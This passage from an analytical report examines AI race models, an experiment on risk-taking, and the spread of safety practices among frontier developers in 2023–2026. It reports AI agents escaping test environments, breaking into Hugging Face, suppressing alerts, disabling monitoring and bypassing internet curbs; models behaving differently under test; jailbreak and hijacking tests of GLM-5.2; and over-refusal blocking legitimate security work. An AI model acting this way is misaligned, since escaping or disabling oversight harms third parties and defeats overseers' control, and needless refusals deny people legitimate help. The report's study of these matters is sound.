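These results differ from the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous because they concern a different kind of information. Knowing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut precautions now, while knowing that the rival will notice any cut and can respond gives it a reason not to. Disclosing a company's current speed and safety effort therefore looks more useful than disclosing its exact capabilities, though in practice it is hard to reveal one without the other.

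The models also differ on whether one firm can slow the others by setting an example. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slowly. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown by one laboratory depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory has at stake apart from it, and otherwise they speed up. With four laboratories, the prize must be worth more than eight times that stake for the others to slow down.

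### An experiment on falling behind

Few studies test these ideas on real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved them forward by 1 step. Unsafe moved them forward by 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more points than Safe, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

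Unsafe choices created a risk only for the winner. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. When it was 60%, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Both differed from the 10% group, which the researchers added later, by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression coefficients suggest fewer Unsafe choices at higher risk, but a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

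The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it too were about 1.9 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was not quite statistically significant.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people take risks, than for people copying a rival's risk-taking. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so those who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each participant's first choice. The same coefficients imply that after choosing Unsafe, participants who were ahead were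 more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

Both results are limited as evidence about companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in every round, which would have tempted even someone who didn't care about the race. A failure hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on others. A company also has to consider customers, safety staff, regulators and its reputation, and it makes such decisions over months instead of in two minutes.

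### Which assumptions produce the conclusions

The table compares the models on whether capability knowledge spreads between rivals, whether safety knowledge does, and whether developers gain anything from taking care besides a lower risk of disaster.

| Model | Do rivals share capability knowledge? | Do they share safety knowledge? | Other reward for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | No | None |
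| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm pays for its own speed | Each firm pays for its own safety | None in the basic trade-off |
| Gan | No when racing, completely under ideal open source | No when racing | None |
| Polborn | No | No | None |
| Choi and colleagues | No, but their technologies are similar | Yes, by watching a rival's release | Liability for part of the harm |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | No | Yes, through a common safety threshold | None |
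| *Racing to Ruin* | No | No safety research | None |

Gan's open-source case shows how much the spread of capabilities matters. If every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately, a laboratory that speeds up advances its rivals equally and gains no lead. It also bears all the danger that its research adds to the common frontier. This removes both reasons to race, so the laboratories choose the same pace as they would under a common rule.

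*Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite effect, because sharing removes a team's existing lead but the team can still gain a new one by cutting precautions. In Gan's case, rivals also receive whatever a laboratory gains by hurrying. So sharing past results brings rivals closer together and makes them less careful, and only sharing all future results removes the reward for speed.

AI development is closer to the first situation, because the newest methods stay private. Faster copying alone would do little to produce the result Gan describes. If rivals could copy everything after six months, no laboratory could stay more than six months ahead, but laboratories that were level would still gain as much as before from pulling a month ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and people who would misuse published findings, so the result does not show that open release is safer overall.

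Safety knowledge has more consistent effects. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint less of a sacrifice and easier to sustain. In Gan's model, it reduces risk, but the laboratories use part of the improvement to go faster. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old speed. Because they are racing, they raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

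Firms in these two models don't choose whether to share what they learn about safety. A firm in Gan's model would have good reason to share it, since a catastrophe at a rival would destroy its own business too. But sharing would also let the rival go faster, and the firm might no longer want to share if customers paid extra for a safer product.

### When competition rewards care

Most of these models leave out customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so they could not show competition rewarding safety even if it did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It points out that safety and product quality are hard to separate. An AI model that invents fewer facts, follows instructions more reliably and doesn't leak a client's data is both safer and easier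 to sell.

The same paper argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A calculation shows why a company might treat the two kinds of risk differently. Suppose a test costs $5 million to run and delays a release by a month, losing another $20 million in sales. If the test has an 80% chance of catching a fault that would drive away $40 million of business, it saves $32 million on average, so a firm interested only in profit will run it.

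Now suppose the test would prevent a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs society $1 trillion. The test is then worth $1 billion to society. But a firm worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the test is worth only $10 million to its owners, which is less than it costs. A firm worth $100 billion would run the test, because it would be worth $100 million to its owners. A rich leader may therefore have more reason to take care than a struggling follower, even if both are equally selfish.

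Greater liability would bring a developer's incentives closer to society's interests. *The Suicide Region* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, calculates how much liability a developer would need to face for waiting to be worthwhile. Choi and colleagues give a rule for a firm without competitors. If users gain $3 for every $1 of the firm's profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, and it will release at the right time for society if it also pays for a quarter of any harm. With two firms, the same rule aligns only their joint interest with society's, and each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

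A quarter of the harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe is $250 billion, far more than the smaller firm in the example could pay. Choi and colleagues also doubt that governments can do much to reduce first-mover advantages or make the technologies less alike. They therefore see a case for rules that require risk assessment before release, such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

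## Which safety practices have spread among leading developers, and why?

The economic models give conflicting answers on whether competition makes developers less careful, but public records show when developers adopted some of their precautions. Four practices began at one or two companies and later appeared at their rivals: training on human feedback, system cards, frontier safety frameworks and embedded outside evaluators. They differ in how much they slow a developer down, whether they improve the product, and how much of them outsiders can see.

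### Training on human feedback

To train a model on human feedback, a developer asks people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer, and rewards the main model for answers that the second model rates highly. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a program.

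OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and made the resulting InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3, although this leaves out what OpenAI paid people to write and compare answers.

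Anthropic published its own version in April 2022. DeepMind used the method for its chatbot Sparrow that September, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023. These companies followed OpenAI's product by about three to 18 months, and no law or agreement required them to. A model that does what people ask is easier to sell, and the same training can teach it to refuse harmful requests.

The commercial motive also affects what the training rewards, because people often like answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please, and attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' ratings. Every leading developer now trains models on human ratings, but the effect on safety depends on what each one tells its raters to prefer.

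### System cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The idea grew out of model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed in 2019. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card described tests by more than 50 outside experts. One team, which later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic published a similar document for Claude 2 in July 2023, and Google included safety tests in its Gemini report that December.

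Writing a model card takes much less time than running the tests it reports, and a company in a hurry can postpone both. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the version experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and dated its card 20 August. Both companies still published a card, which suggests they thought having none would look bad.

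Outsiders can see whether a card exists and when it came out, but the developer chooses most of its content. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to the US and UK safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay testers, but payment never depends on the results.

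### Frontier safety frameworks

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, three and eight months after Anthropic. Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish their own before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

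Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere all published their safety frameworks in the first days of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had a framework by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. METR also counted how many of the 12 frameworks included each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
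|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's parameters | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All 12 companies have a process for changing their frameworks, but only eight give conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Nearly all include security for model parameters, probably because a company wants to protect its most valuable asset from theft anyway. The least common element is thorough testing, without which a company may never find out that its model has passed a threshold.

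The commitments included in the count also differ widely in wording. NVIDIA is counted as having a halting condition because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Anthropic's framework at the time, version 2.2, specified the trigger. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the company's ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until that standard was in place. xAI sets numerical limits. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the test could check the second limit, but it allows a model to lie almost half the time.

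A safety framework places almost no burden on a developer until a model reaches a threshold, when it may delay a release by months. It also has little value to customers. How strict a framework is therefore becomes clear only when following it would be expensive, and even then the decision belongs to someone inside the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

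### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development in February 2026. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only a developer with a lead can be careful without falling behind. But Anthropic published the original pledge while competing with larger companies, so it presumably once thought it could keep the pledge without such a lead.

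The rewritten policy relies more on disclosure, through published plans and Risk Reports. METR reviewed part of the February 2026 Risk Report with access to non-public material, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public text. Outsiders gained more information about the company's risks but lost a commitment about what it would do if those risks became too high.

Other developers had already made some of their safeguards conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a similar provision in a footnote. METR notes that Google DeepMind can treat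 its security for a dangerous model as adequate if it matches the security that others apply to models with similar capabilities.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get a dangerous capability from one company, a second company that withholds it loses customers and prevents little harm. But this assumes that the second model adds no new danger, which may be false if it is cheaper, easier to use or slightly more capable. The clauses also mean that one careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their standards. OpenAI requires itself to announce any change, which makes this less likely to happen unnoticed.

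### Embedded outside evaluators

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's main example is a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

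On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's commitment in full, including his comparison with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

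Anthropic carried out the central part within five weeks. It first partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access.

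Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs approval to publish.

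OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring.

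These investigations are useful but narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo without being pre-approved by OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

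The publication rules limit what assessors can disclose. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil the September pledge.

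Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

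Gyges doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement is a real check. METR has few staff, and some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic can also end the access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, since it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. These are strong reasons not to call the evaluators regulators. But the access has produced information that outsiders did not have, such as METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's AI development had sped up.

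### What prompted the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). For two weeks it also stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

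On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, stopping all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to incidents over the summer. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised, OpenAI later shelved the October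 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Incidents and internal tests explain these decisions better than competition does. Each pause came within weeks of a company's own incident or worrying test result, and mostly covered the kind of work that had gone wrong. If the companies had been responding to each other's restraint, they would probably have slowed down together, but Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that reportedly led OpenAI to stop. The two companies did pause in the same month, and OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to examine its tests, but Anthropic also had its own breaches to deal with.

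Competition may have affected how long the pauses lasted. Two weeks is short for repairing a monitoring system, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted the largest run. But outsiders do not know how much time the repairs needed, or how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals.

The August decisions also give mixed evidence about written commitments. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But Anthropic paused some of its training six months after deleting its promise to pause.

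### Adoption on paper and in practice

By July 2026 OpenAI had had a safety framework for two and a half years, published system cards and used outside testers, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. These practices mostly covered models about to be released, whereas the agents were running on experimental models inside the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from such models while training and testing them. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

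A court has yet to decide whether these claims are true. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. The same article says OpenAI had itself reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This monitoring would appear as a safeguard on a list of adopted practices, although it did not always work.

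Direct tests of safeguards are more informative. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks trying to defeat part of its monitoring and security for internal agents, and the employee found several new weaknesses. Few other practices have had a comparable public test, so much more is known about which developers adopted them than about how well they worked.

### Why did these practices spread?

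The table compares the four practices.

| Practice | Cost in speed | Benefit to the product | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Small | Large | How the model behaves, but not what raters were told |
| System cards | Small for the document, larger for the tests | Small, though business customers may use the information | Whether and when a card appears |
| Frameworks | Small until a model reaches a threshold, then possibly months | Little, apart from protection against theft | The text, but seldom whether the company follows it |
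| Embedded evaluators | Staff time, and a risk of leaking secrets | Little | The terms of access and whatever the evaluators may publish |

Commercial value best explains why training on human feedback spread without public pressure and became almost universal. It explains little about the other three practices. A framework that delays a release costs the developer money, and an evaluator who publishes embarrassing findings may do so too.

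The spread of system cards and the first frameworks fits the explanation that companies copy each other for the sake of reputation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed, when both were competing with Anthropic for staff and for the trust of governments. The explanation also fits the promises about evaluators. Altman matched Amodei's promise at once, while public concern about the Hugging Face attack was high, but OpenAI later delivered a weaker version. A company that copies others for its reputation has most reason to copy what outsiders can see, which in September was the promise.

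The publication dates are evidence that agreement among firms helped spread safety frameworks. Several companies published within days of the Paris deadline, whereas companies acting independently would probably have published at scattered times. An agreement could therefore get later companies to publish, though without penalties it could not get all of them to. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which leading companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, may have had a similar effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its pilot supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

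These practices first spread before laws required them, but legislation makes them harder to abandon. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and the report must include how far outside evaluators took part. Publishing a model card six weeks after a full release would violate this rule. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

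The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under the code, a signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This rule resembles the pledge that Anthropic removed, except that a regulator can ask how the company reached its judgement.

These rules help make safety practices permanent but do less to make them strict. California lets each developer define its own thresholds, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. The suit against OpenAI shows another way the law can give voluntary practices force. California argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, and it is suing under general laws against public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. If the state wins, breaking a published promise will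 become more expensive, so companies might keep their promises more carefully or make vaguer ones.

### How safety knowledge accumulates

Safety methods, like training methods, improve when developers can build on one another's work. Outside evaluators help by bringing the same tests to different companies. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5 used METR's measure of task length and a virology test from SecureBio. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A method that worked at one company could therefore be useful at the other three.

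Outside review can improve a safety test as well as spread it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them for dangerous tasks to see how much harm a malicious user could do with them. It asked outsiders to check the method, revised it in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. Another developer that wants to release a model openly can start from the revised method.

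In 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made up more answers. A company that tested only its own models might not have noticed how differently a model could balance declining to answer against the risk of making something up.

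The exercise covered only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests this may be because work on unreleased models might have attracted regulators' attention. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

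Suppose three developers agree that if one finds its model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, all three will stop training comparable models until they have adequate safeguards. Felstead thinks such a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available. But a court might treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which is one of the main things competition law exists to prevent. Even OpenAI's charter could raise this problem, because it commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the rival would require an agreement with it.

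Felstead accepts that most safety collaborations might survive a legal challenge but argues that uncertainty alone deters companies from collaborating. That uncertainty increased in December 2024, when the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. One proposed remedy is to extend a law that already makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages to the actual loss. That law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would need to add an exception for pauses linked to a specific danger. Another proposal is to copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. New guidelines would be quicker because they don't need a vote in Congress.

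Antitrust law does not stop a company from pausing by itself or publishing an account of its own accident, so it does not explain everything that companies fail to share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has had an agreement to exchange safety information since March 2025. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how it works are public, so outsiders cannot tell how much members learn from it.

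Commercial secrecy is probably the larger obstacle to sharing results. Details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model misbehaves, but they may also help a rival build a better one. OpenAI's standard contract treats an assessor's work on an unreleased model, including the model's outputs, as confidential and requires written approval before publication. Companies can reasonably withhold a description that would help attackers or competitors. But if they also withhold the finding itself, a rival whose model has the same flaw may not look for it until the rival has its own incident.

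## Do safety practices reach followers as fast as capabilities do?

The lag for a safety practice, like the lag for a capability, is the time between when a leader first adopted it and when a follower did. For frontier safety frameworks, the starting date is September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one. For dangerous-capability evaluations, a reasonable starting date is March 2023, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a test of whether the model could copy itself.

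| Developer | First frontier safety framework | Lag | First published dangerous-capability evaluation | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months | April 2024, for Llama 3 | 13 months |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (full) | 17 or 23 months | August 2025, for Grok 4 | 29 months |
| Z.ai | None for GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Over 32 months | Cyber test scores by August 2026 | At most 41 months |
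| DeepSeek | None by December 2025 | Over 26 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | None by December 2025 | Over 26 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | None by December 2025 | Over 26 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moonshot | None by December 2025 | Over 26 months | Unclear | Unclear |

A framework counts as missing here if it is not among the 12 that METR counted in December 2025. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, also lists frameworks for Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The dates of first evaluations are harder to establish because a company may test its models privately or report the results only in Chinese.

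By most estimates, followers are four to eight months behind in capability, so safety frameworks have taken at least twice as long to spread. The typical framework lag is probably longer than Meta's or xAI's, because the other five companies' lags were still growing at the last date in the table.

A follower with weaker models has some excuse for adopting a practice later, because it reaches dangerous capabilities later. One way to allow for this is to calculate

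extra delay = lag in the practice − lag in capability.

The extra delay is zero if the follower adopts the practice at the same level of capability as the leader did. Z.ai was about six months behind the leaders when it released GLM-5.2, so its extra delay was more than 26 months. Meta's extra delay would be five months even if its capabilities lagged by a year. These figures are rough because capability lags change over time and the Paris deadline probably influenced when Meta and xAI published.

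### Where a count of documents misleads

A company can quickly copy a safety framework, so publishing one is weak evidence that the company follows it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a complete example written for an imaginary developer, and it is in the public domain in English, French and Chinese. Lack of access to the knowledge therefore doesn't explain why a follower has no framework.

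Promises are also weak evidence of safety practice. Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither was among the 12 companies in METR's count. The table may understate what Mistral has done, because the company signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires a framework but does not always require the developer to publish it.

Evaluations are also hard to count, because developers often report cyber benchmarks to advertise a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, distinguishes a benchmark, which tests whether a model can do a task, from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which assesses how that ability changes a credible route to harm. A score of 80% on finding software flaws doesn't show whether a criminal gang could now do something it couldn't do before. The table lists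 only benchmark scores for Z.ai, so Z.ai may not have published an evaluation by the stricter definition.

### How the followers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies in six areas to make their safety practices comparable and so put pressure on them through their reputations. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned grades using 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and reporting, along with a survey of the companies. The grades convert to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

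eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, and Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai came in between. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), had already found a clear divide between the same top three and the rest. On safety frameworks it gave each of the three a C+ and nobody else more than a D+.

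The ranking does not follow the dates in the table. xAI had a framework and a published evaluation but received an F, while Z.ai had no framework for its main model and did not. The reviewers may have thought xAI's documents were weak. The survey may also have mattered, since none of the three companies with an F answered it and Z.ai did. But failing to answer can't fully explain the grades, because Alibaba didn't answer either and did not receive an F.

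An index of this kind mainly measures what companies disclose and promise. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Changes in score between the two editions also cannot show whether followers are catching up, because the institute changed its numerical scale. Axios' headline refers to companies retreating from their pledges, and if leaders abandon a practice, the gap could narrow without followers improving.

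### GLM-5.2: similar capability, weaker safeguards

GLM-5.2 allows a more direct comparison because CAISI tested both its capabilities and its safeguards. Its capabilities were similar overall to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI published the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities when it released GPT-5.2. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an AI agent.

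GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI sent it. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten tasks in building working attacks on browser software, without an openly malicious request, it refused none of them. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on how the user phrases a request.

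On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. It did best against hijacking, where none of 31 public attacks succeeded. But the American models withstood CAISI's custom attacks for longer.

These comparisons favour the American models in one respect. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its service, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. The results therefore apply to downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 and may understate the protection on Z.ai's service. They may also understate how easily someone could misuse a downloaded copy, because CAISI used only prompts and did not modify the model.

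The safety non-profit SaferAI reached a harsher conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, based on a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 cyber result agrees with CAISI's result on building attacks. CAISI did see some refusals on biology, perhaps because its questions were more obviously sensitive.

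The Next Web does not give the number of tasks or describe them, so it is hard to tell how many a model should have refused. Refusing every task would also do harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on the leading American models had blocked its requests. GLM-5.2 does worse in SaferAI's test because it helps with cyber tasks, but that help was useful to Hugging Face.

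### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its parameters. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai had trained it to find software flaws, and according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, its cyber capability developed faster than expected. The card gives these scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
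|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

Z.ai ran the GLM tests itself, but its ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly close to the 21.4% that CAISI measured independently. This gives some reason to trust Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3.

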